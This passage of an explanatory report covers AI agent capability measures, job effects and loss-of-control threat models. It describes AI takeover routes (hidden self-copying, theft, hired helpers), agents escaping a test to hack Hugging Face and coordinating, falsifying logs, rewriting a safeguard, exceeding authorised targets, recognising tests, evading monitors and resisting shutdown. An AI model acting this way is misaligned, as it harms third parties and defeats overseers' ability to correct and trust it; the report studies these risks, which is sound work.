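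These results are more informative than most tests because the tasks are real, but the researchers chose which tasks to delegate. If they mostly delegated tasks they expected agents to do well, the success rate for their work as a whole would be lower than 46%. They may also delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would make the success rate rise more slowly than the agents improve.

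Over the six months before September 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that needs one correction in an afternoon may still save a lot of time, but someone who understands the work well enough to correct it has to be available.

The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A company that expects to build its next product with those agents might spend that much, but few accounting firms would.

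### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The nonprofit evaluator METR uses a different measure, the time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it with three sets of tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and timed skilled people on them. They then fitted a curve for each model, which can be written as:

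P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, and h is the model's horizon, the value of t at which P is one half. The constant k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released that November, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026).

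If k were 0.6, a model with a five-hour horizon would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about half an hour, and at least 95% of the time only on tasks shorter than about two minutes. A firm that needs reliable results can therefore delegate only tasks much shorter than the horizon, unless it can check the work easily.

Longer horizons are also harder to measure. METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work to time two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the public models' abilities in AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

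METR's graph uses software engineering tasks, and results from freelance work suggest that it is a mistake to read it as a sign that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that many people read it this way. When the Center for AI Safety sorted its freelance projects by how long they had taken people, AI's success rate rose slightly as the projects got longer, so the curve has no meaningful horizon. Models could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours.

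Even within AI research, performance on METR's tasks seems to overstate performance at work. OpenAI's agents completed slightly less than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026, which suggests a horizon of roughly three hours. A model from another company had reached almost five hours on METR's tasks eleven months earlier, and models have improved a great deal since. The two sets of tasks differ, but a busy colleague may not provide the clear instructions and fixed scoring method that a test designer usually does.

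### Whether AI improves more slowly when results are hard to check

The way developers train models may explain the "growing chasm" Kapoor and colleagues describe between checkable and open-ended work. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. A computer can score a program by running it, but nobody has an equally good way to score a marketing plan. If a developer used an AI judge as easily fooled as the one in the freelance tests, training might reward work that only looks good.

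Some of the evidence is consistent with AI improving fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire*, where a win is easy to verify, to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. In Epoch's own office tasks, models did best at coding and data analysis and worst at work that required judgment.

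But the freelance results are strong evidence against a general slowdown. The top automation rate on these projects rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, even though no program can decide whether a client would like an animated advertisement. Models may still be worse at this kind of work than at programming, but skill at the parts a program can check, such as writing the code that draws an animation, may carry over to the rest.

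Tasks that are easy to check can still be hard for AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a new training method. They were scored on how much their method improved a model, compared with a method from a recent research paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Inference code is also fairly easy to test, but OpenAI's agents failed at most of it. How easy a task is to check, how novel it is and how many connected parts it has each seem to explain part of the pattern.

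### Use and productivity across the economy

Tests of what AI could do for a firm don't show whether firms use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis studied AI adoption in workplaces and found that use falls short of the industry's claims, according to Potts (2026), *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*.

The best data on AI adoption come from surveys like the one in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Monroe, 2026), which asks a nationally representative sample of workers how they use AI in their jobs. An AI company's own records cover only its customers, who are likely to be unusually keen on AI. But a survey can count someone who asks a chatbot one question a week as a user, and workers may misjudge how much time AI saves them. To find out whether AI is taking over work, researchers would need to know which tasks people have stopped doing.

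Many jobs also include a lot of work that an agent cannot do from a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Mollick (2026) thinks that Fable 5.2 is almost as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks they could do on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. A property manager might use AI to write every letter to tenants and still spend most of the day showing flats and dealing with plumbers.

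Modest productivity gains would be hard to detect in national figures. Suppose AI saved 5% of the time spent on cognitive work, which accounts for about a third of US output by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. If workers used all of that time productively, output would rise by about 1.7%. Spread over three years, this would add less than 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which varies by more than that for other reasons. But workers might spend the saved time writing more drafts of the same document, in which case output would not rise.

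The same problem exists inside a company. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, and those who used its coding agent more tended to run more experiments. But eWeek points out that the researchers also had much more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the agent. Running more experiments also doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries.

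### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The cause is unclear, though the report names AI as a possibility.

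The 700,000 is a count of jobs that disappeared, but the 1.5 million depends on the growth rate assumed for the trend. In a workforce of 50 million, for example, assuming growth of 1.5% a year instead of 1% would add about 1.6 million expected jobs after six years. Hiring before the pandemic may also have been too fast to last.

The timing makes it unlikely that AI started the decline. In April 2023, GPT-4 was about a month old, and two and a half years later the best agent could still complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects. Technology companies' unusually heavy hiring during the pandemic and rising interest rates are better explanations for the early period. The Federal Reserve had raised rates from near zero to about 5% in a little over a year, which made expansion more expensive. Firms may also have moved some work abroad.

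AI could still have contributed, particularly since 2025. A team that works 10% faster, for example, may not need to replace the next person who leaves. Employers might also hire less because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case AI would have reduced jobs before taking over the tasks. Both explanations would produce fewer hires and few layoffs, but so would a long period of caution about interest rates.

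Firm-level data could separate these explanations better than national totals. If AI is doing the work, firms that use it heavily should produce as much or more while hiring fewer people. If demand is weak, output should fall along with hiring, whether or not the firm uses AI. Researchers would also have to compare similar firms, since those that adopt AI early may already have been growing faster.

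Low hiring of beginners could weaken human control even if AI is not its main cause. Firms usually find their future experts among the beginners they hire, and current agents need experts to catch mistakes like Astra's false research finding. If firms hire few beginners for several years, fewer people will later be able to check an agent's work or take it over.

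## Whether losing control of AI depends on robots

A firm loses some control over its AI, even without robots, when it loses the staff who could check an agent's work. Researchers disagree about how far such losses of control could go. AI could probably do enormous harm without robots, but keeping power against people's wishes is harder because AI would need either people who keep working for it or machines that can replace them.

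### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counts a scenario as loss of control only if AI systems operate "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do damage. The tendency could come from misalignment, where a system behaves in ways its developers or users did not intend, or from a person who tells the system to escape control.

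None of the abilities on the report's list requires a body. They include deceiving and persuading people, carrying out long plans, evading monitoring, and copying itself to other computers. An AI's opportunities to use these abilities depend on where people use it and what they allow it to do. For example, an AI that manages cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

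In February 2026, the report concluded that AI systems showed early signs of these abilities but could not yet cause a loss of control. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. Some of that evidence is already dated, because the self-copying results the report charts came from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are far weaker than today's best models. But in September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) still listed long-term planning, hiding actions and resisting shutdown among the things AI would have to get much better at.

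Other definitions are looser. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers the risk of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, illustrate the difference with a coding agent that wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European definition but not under the international one, because people easily regained control. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees of loss of control.

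| Degree | What happens | Approximate boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Harm that people can contain fairly easily | Less than $1.4 billion of damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that is difficult but possible to contain | Above $1.4 billion |
| Strict loss of control | Damage as severe and permanent as possible | Human extinction |

The $1.4 billion is the US government's 2011 threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national event, adjusted for inflation. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control, but only 12 were detailed enough for them to estimate the cost. Their estimates ranged from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the 12 scenarios ended in extinction.

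The grading is meant to reflect both how severe an event is and how long it lasts, but the researchers used the same cost estimate for both, so it cannot separate a brief, very expensive disaster from a lasting one. That distinction matters most to the question of robots, because an AI without robots might cause a disaster and still be unable to stay in control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. It adds that a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, since people could survive in a world they no longer run.

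### Taking power through computers, money and people

A misaligned AI could escape human control without using robots. It could hide its behaviour from its developers and copy itself to computers they don't control. It could then earn or steal money, and pay or persuade people to do whatever it cannot do itself. Eventually it could have so much influence over governments, weapons or essential services that nobody could remove it.

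This argument came up in a dispute over extinction. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, and two colleagues studied whether AI could kill everyone with nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that killing everyone would be very hard, though not impossible. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population.

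The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control without killing nearly as many people. In 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 8,000 of the country's population.

The example's numbers are right, but it leaves out the German army, which was already fighting on Dutch soil. The Dutch surrendered to an enemy that could bomb the next city and then occupy the country. An AI without robots would need another credible threat, such as control of a power grid, and people willing to enforce its orders afterwards.

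The Observatory suggests that an AI could hack a bank and hire people. Money would not be much of an obstacle. Paying 1,000 people $50,000 a year costs $50 million, and thieves have taken far more than that from a single cryptocurrency exchange. Keeping the plan secret would be harder. If each helper had a 1% chance a year of exposing it, 50 helpers would keep it secret for a year about 61% of the time, and 500 would do so less than 1% of the time. The plan is more likely to stay secret if each person gets an innocent-looking errand and knows nothing worth exposing.

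The last step is the weakest. As Jones argues, an attacker needs to break only one essential link to do great damage, but ruling requires many people to keep obeying. Governments could disconnect data centres and would have strong reasons to once they recognised the danger, but they might hesitate if hospitals, banks and armies all relied on the same models.

Taking control would be much easier for an AI with human allies. A government or company might protect a system that was making it rich or powerful, and would already have police, lawyers and engineers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that people could cause a loss of control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. Takeover without robots is therefore possible in principle, but it depends on many people helping, knowingly or not.

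### AI that still needs people

A more reassuring argument starts from AI's dependence on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI that killed those people would soon shut down too, so one that planned ahead would keep them alive until machines could replace them.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed self-sufficient AI as a milestone for this reason. The test is whether AI systems could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, build power stations and repair all the equipment involved. AI systems capable of all this could still fail the test if people were running the power stations when they died, because the electricity might fail before the AI could build and deploy robots.

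Vermeer's team took the opposite approach and reached a similar conclusion. They found that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the physical systems that create the threat, got help from humans while hiding its actions, and kept operating after society collapsed. It would have to keep operating because isolated communities would survive the first attack.

The argument assumes that the AI wants to survive and understands what it depends on. An AI that lacked either that desire or that understanding could still cause a catastrophe. One of Vermeer's own scenarios also needs less follow-up than the others, because it involves greenhouse gases that remain in the air for centuries after production stops.

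People would have more protection if AI needed nearly all of them. Timothy B. Lee, who writes Understanding AI, debated how many people AI needs with Cotra in Asterisk magazine (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could fall to thousands, with millions of robots doing the rest of the work. Lee thinks it would stay much higher because the remaining jobs are scattered around the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be there.

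Even Cotra's current estimate of how many workers AI would need is less than 2% of humanity, so that need would not protect everyone. Once AI needed only a few thousand people, those it had coerced or who had willingly joined it might be enough.

An AI that depended on people would need some kinds of help sooner than others. A data centre without backup power stops within moments of losing electricity, but one that lost a tenth of its chips each year would still have more than half of them after six years (0.9^6 ≈ 0.53). An AI that could keep the electricity on might therefore have years to learn how to make chips.

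AI might need a long time to learn to run the chip industry without people. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the industry vanished, leaving only their machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart it, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on much of this knowledge while those workers are still there, because the companies want to produce more chips. If they do, ordinary commercial automation will remove AI's dependence on the workers without any AI having to plot for it.

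Rulers can depend on the people they rule, as kings have always depended on farmers and soldiers. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly hold power while people still did essential physical jobs. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society by giving instructions to people who wear cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. But he doubts they would put up with it. To refuse, they would have to know what they were supporting and be able to act together, but a technician who repairs a power line may not know which computers it serves.

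Self-sufficiency is therefore a much better threshold for extinction than for loss of control.

### Robots that build robots

Robots could quickly end AI's dependence on human workers if they could build more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more factories, so the whole system doubles about once a year. Finally, very small machines might copy themselves in days or weeks. This last estimate relies on comparisons with living things and on manufacturing trends, so it is far more speculative than the estimate of yearly doubling.

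In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026) of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving calculated the second stage from official US data on what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, buys ore, electricity and machinery. Binder added the robots and chips needed to replace workers, then worked out how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. Using American production methods from 2017, output could double roughly every year, or every 20 months if owners reinvested only half of it.

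The economy grows much more slowly today than it could with robots, because new factories are useless without people to run them. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. A country that could manufacture robot workers would have a reason to invest far more.

Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences over time. The last column below assumes that companies build 50,000 humanoids in 2026, as Counterpoint forecasts, and that annual production then grows at the same rate. Lee mentions 100 million robots as the lower end of what replacing people would require.

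| Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Year in which total humanoids built passes 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1,024 times | 2036 |
| 20 months | 64 times | 2042 |
| 2 years | 32 times | 2045 |
| 3 years | 10 times | 2053 |

Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* found an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot, although humanoid shipments are now growing much faster. It also found that the supply of high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. If humanoid production doubled every year, it would pass that limit in 2030. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond.

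Lee's worry about durability matters most when growth is slow. If each robot lasted three years and production doubled every year, seven-eighths of all the robots ever built would still be working, because most would be nearly new. If production doubled every three years, only half would still be working.

Binder's calculation describes an economy that is already automated, and automating it would take longer. In his model of the transition, total production takes several years to double. Electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions.

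A few jobs that only people could do would not necessarily stop this. Binder argues that if machines did 19 tasks out of 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because people from those 19 tasks could all move to the last one. Moving workers in this way explains much of the gap between his forecast and Jones and Tonetti's formula, in which automating 95% of tasks raised output only 3.6-fold when people's work on the rest stayed the same. Which result was closer would depend on retraining. If only a quarter of the displaced workers moved, Binder's limit would fall from twentyfold to less than sixfold.

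The first step of Binder's argument is the most doubtful. Binder claims that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some of those jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. This is nearly true by definition, but we can infer little from it about the period before AI can do every remote job. GPT-6 Astra can already do a lot of office work, yet it still struggles with awkward movements and careful contact.

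Binder has a good answer to Brooks on hands. Amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis made of two rigid fingers on a cable, so a capable mind can achieve a lot with a crude gripper. But they can feel some tension through the cable, and they already have a lifetime of experience handling objects. Binder also expects companies to redesign work around machines, which would reduce the need for humanlike fingers.

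Fast growth gives power to whoever controls the machines. If that is a dictator or a company, the result might be terrible, but it would not be loss of control under the international definition, because somebody would still be in control. The AI itself would gain power only if people put it in charge of the machines or failed to stop it from taking control of them.

The second possibility, described in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), is that a single software update puts millions of robots under the control of an enemy, such as a hostile state or a rogue AI. In one of the paper's scenarios, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads. Repairs might then be slow, because robots would have taken over the jobs in which people learned repair skills. Such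 an attack would require a weakness shared by many machines, but not self-sufficient AI or even good robot hands.

### Losing influence without a revolt

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people might also lose control without any attack. Governments need people's taxes and military service, and firms need their labour, so both have reasons to pay attention to what people want. Those reasons weaken as AI takes over the work. Organisations that keep people in charge of decisions may fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones hand over more decisions to AI. Eventually, people may be unable to take those decisions back because none of them know how to run the organisation.

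Binder makes a similar argument about states. Rulers who get their money from oil can ignore their citizens, and often do. He warns that full automation could make every state resemble a petrostate.

The argument's weakest assumption is that people have political influence mainly because others need their work. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, and pensioners have a great deal of influence in many countries. These examples show that laws and habits can outlast the need for someone's labour, but not that they would if hardly anyone's labour mattered. Norway's government still depends on millions of taxpayers, and pensioners have working relatives whose support governments also need.

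Office automation could begin this process without robots. A government might come to depend much more on taxing the companies that own AI than on taxing office workers. But it would still need people to grow food, repair roads and enforce the law. Soldiers may refuse a leader's order to fire on a crowd, and armed robots would remove that check on the leader's power. Drones may weaken it before robots can do ordinary work, because they let a small number of loyal people do what once required an army.

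Researchers disagree about whether disempowerment counts as loss of control. The Singapore Consensus includes cases in which people passively give up control, while the international report's chapter on loss of control focuses on AI that actively undermines it. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their grading because its effects are so uncertain, so its absence from their 12 scenarios does not suggest that it is unlikely.

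### What could slow AI down

Sceptics answer that all of this would take a long time. Six years ago, Lee wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to appear everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, and their maker has grown a lot, but most places still don't have them. He expects it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a robot with all of a person's abilities to 100 million cheap, reliable ones.

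Binder replies that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the only question is whether an industrial explosion will eventually happen, but a few more years could be very valuable to people trying to prepare. Cotra limits her reply to AI companies and their suppliers. She expects them to adopt new systems within about two years of the systems becoming capable enough, because these firms like new technology and face little consumer regulation. Her estimate is more plausible for chip designers than for the mines and shipping lines that chip factories depend on.

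People can also limit what AI may do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions it needs for its task, and taking special care with infrastructure, military systems and AI research. A program that forecasts electricity demand, for instance, does not need permission to disconnect a power station. Such limits work even if nobody can tell whether the AI is misaligned. They would also reduce harm from ordinary malfunctions, which Stix and colleagues expect to continue even if researchers solve alignment.

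Governments can act quickly when they are alarmed. Binder notes that the US temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5 days after its release. Keeping strict limits for decades would be harder, because a firm or country that relaxed them could gain a large advantage. Vermeer and colleagues found few, if any, general restrictions on robots that would not also harm economic competitiveness. They suggest requiring better security, banning the riskiest combinations of abilities, and favouring specialised robots over general ones. For example, a robot fixed to a factory floor is much less useful to a hijacker than one that can move around.

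A related objection is that an AI can be capable without having power, a distinction that Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise. An AI may know how to run a bank, but it cannot do so until somebody gives it the accounts and the legal authority. This is a strong objection to scenarios in which an AI takes over the world soon after becoming highly capable, but it is weak against gradual disempowerment, in which people choose to hand over the accounts because the AI does a better job.

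### If office automation comes long before capable robots

Suppose AI could do nearly all office work in 2030, but robots remained clumsy until 2045. For those 15 years, AI would need people to maintain power lines and chip factories, and people would need AI for payrolls, software and much of their medical advice. Either side could hurt the other, but people would find it harder to act together. Electricians work for thousands of employers, and a strike that shut down the AI might also shut down hospitals. Copies of one AI model could coordinate more easily if they shared a goal and could communicate.

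Physical workers would at least have more bargaining power than before, because the supply of their labor would limit economic growth. But companies would then be so keen to develop robots that the period might be shorter than 15 years.

People would get plenty of warning about job losses, because these show up in national statistics, but they might get very little about a misaligned AI that behaved well while it gained access. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which warning signs are best to watch.

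If robotics advanced slowly, AI would depend on people to keep it running, so human extinction would be less likely and people would have longer to correct mistakes. Slow progress in robotics would do little to prevent an attack through computer networks. People who assumed they could always shut AI down might also carelessly hand over so much to it that shutting it down became unthinkable.

### If both arrive together

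If capable robots arrived within a year or two of capable office agents, the period of mutual dependence would be much shorter, but it would not disappear, because somebody would still have to build the first robot factories. Binder estimates that even a determined effort would need several years to double total production. People would probably do much of that work, for high wages, and could lose their bargaining power when they finished.

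The warning signs would be easier to see than those of a misaligned program, which can spread unnoticed, because nobody can hide thousands of new mines, power stations and factories. Deciding how to respond would be difficult while the economy was booming and rival countries were building too. Binder points out that when output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production, so few governments would want to pause first. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows whether AI could manage without them.

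This order is more dangerous for anyone who counts on AI depending on people. It could be less dangerous in one respect, because banks, ministries and armies would have been using AI for fewer years before the physical changes alarmed people.

The safety gained from slow progress in robotics also depends on why progress is slow. If the problem is factories, gears and repairs, robots will become important only as fast as companies can build them, and people can count them as they leave the factory. Cotra suspects that the main problem is software. If so, companies could sell millions of mediocre robots over many years, and a single new AI model could make most of them capable within days.

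## What tests and incidents show about controlling AI agents and robots

If one new model made millions of robots capable, they would all share its faults. The most serious faults so far have appeared in software. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Robots run by general models have caused only minor accidents, and the more alarming results come from staged tests.

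### Four kinds of failure

An AI system can do damage in four ways. It can cause accidents through incompetence, as when Claude Opus 4.6 walked a robot dog into a bin. People can misuse a system that works well. An agent may exceed its instructions by taking unauthorised actions to finish its task, or it may resist correction by interfering when people try to stop it. More capable models should have fewer accidents, but they can do more harm in the other three ways.

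| Failure | Software agents | Robots run by general models |
|---|---|---|
| Accident through incompetence | Common in real use | Real trials, with little damage |
| Misuse by a person | Real attacks | Staged tests |
| Exceeding instructions | Real incidents | No well-documented case |
| Resisting correction | Mostly staged tests | A staged test |

Some of the robot incidents were close calls. In a trial by Berman and colleagues, Grok 4.1 Fast was using a robot dog to look for a table when it saw the dog's reflection in a glass door and sent the dog charging at the glass. People stopped it in time. Researchers have also shown that AI-controlled robots can be misused, getting several to do hazardous things in staged tests, according to Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue*.

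### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, but the agents found ways to get online and leave one another messages, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

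Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

Many of the agents may have had impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Most agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got it. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the attack, while METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scorer worked. On either account, the agents did serious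 damage while trying to pass a test, without any plan to gain power or survive.

Some agents read the messages, recognised that the others were hacking real systems and left without taking part. One hesitated because the attack was unauthorised. When another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated the message as permission and went ahead.

People also missed several chances to stop the agents. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service, which erased the messages, and the tests resumed. The agents were soon communicating again. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on July 20,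 four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

OpenAI already had software that monitored agents' written reasoning but had not used it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. People regained control, so the incident was not a loss of control under the international definition, but it was much more serious than an agent deleting one company's files.

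METR's findings depend on the agents' own records. The investigators had to use AI to read most of them, and agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those examined. OpenAI could also remove confidential information, though METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

Other companies' models have behaved similarly. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by models during cybersecurity tests, including attempts to create fake identities online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

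### Does a model stay within its task?

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would attack the wrong target again. It took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in a nearby system outside the task. Reaching that flag took considerable effort, so a model was unlikely to do it by accident. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a figure of 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort, perhaps because the settings differed.

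OpenAI did not train Astra on this trap, but it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the result is some evidence that the training carried over to a new situation. Astra also did better on broader tests, but not perfectly.

| What OpenAI measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or block | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
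| Took a seriously misaligned action in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The coding tasks came from OpenAI staff. In one, a user asked for an emergency software change, but a safeguard blocked unreviewed code. Astra rewrote the safeguard to allow an exception.

OpenAI cautions that its planted-flag test covers only two systems and one unusual kind of task. A score of zero also does not rule out rare failures. The July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so even a failure rate of one in a thousand could mean dozens of incidents.

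The UK institute's results support this caution. It gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but even with them Astra did not match its perfect score on OpenAI's test.

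### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage over three days. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at high reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence that Astra was either aligned or misaligned.

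Recognising a test could also make a model behave worse. In the UK institute's simulation, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake, so it may have attacked targets it would have left alone in reality. This is only partly reassuring, because other developers' models have attacked real systems after wrongly describing them as simulated.

OpenAI tried to remove the effect by excluding the replayed coding tasks in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still took about 57% fewer seriously misaligned actions than Sol. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra therefore seems to misbehave less often than Sol, but its misbehaviour could be harder to catch with the kind of monitoring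 that OpenAI thinks would have stopped the July attack.

### Will an agent let people stop it?

An agent that exceeds its instructions is less dangerous if people can easily switch it off. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter et al. (2026) gave models a series of problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of runs, despite explicit instructions not to.

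Other researchers doubt that the models were trying to preserve themselves. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro in an earlier version of such a test. It found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that it stopped resisting once the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of the models Schlatter et al. tested showed little sign of resistance.

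These findings are compatible, since models differ and the wording of instructions matters. Knowing the cause helps developers fix the problem, but an agent that ignores a stop command in order to finish a task is still dangerous. The July attack had a similar cause.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research tried a version of the test on a robot. A language model had to patrol a room with a robot dog. A big red button in view was marked as the robot's shutdown switch. When the model saw a person press the button, it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for instance by changing the shutdown code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. With only ten real trials, the true rate on the real robot could be from about 7% to 65%.

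The model could resist only because the robot's stop button depended on code that the model could edit. A switch that cut power to the motors would have stopped the robot anyway. Similarly, *The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that a model's output does nothing until another program executes it. Developers can therefore put the stop control in the harness, where the model cannot change it. The paper also notes that the shutdown tests are artificial and that nobody knows how often agents resist in real use. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tries to make such tests more realistic by inserting shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing ordinary programming work.

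### Teams of agents

A team of agents can also cause harm when each agent does only its own part, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which did far more than anyone had asked. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine copies, one acting as manager and eight as programmers.

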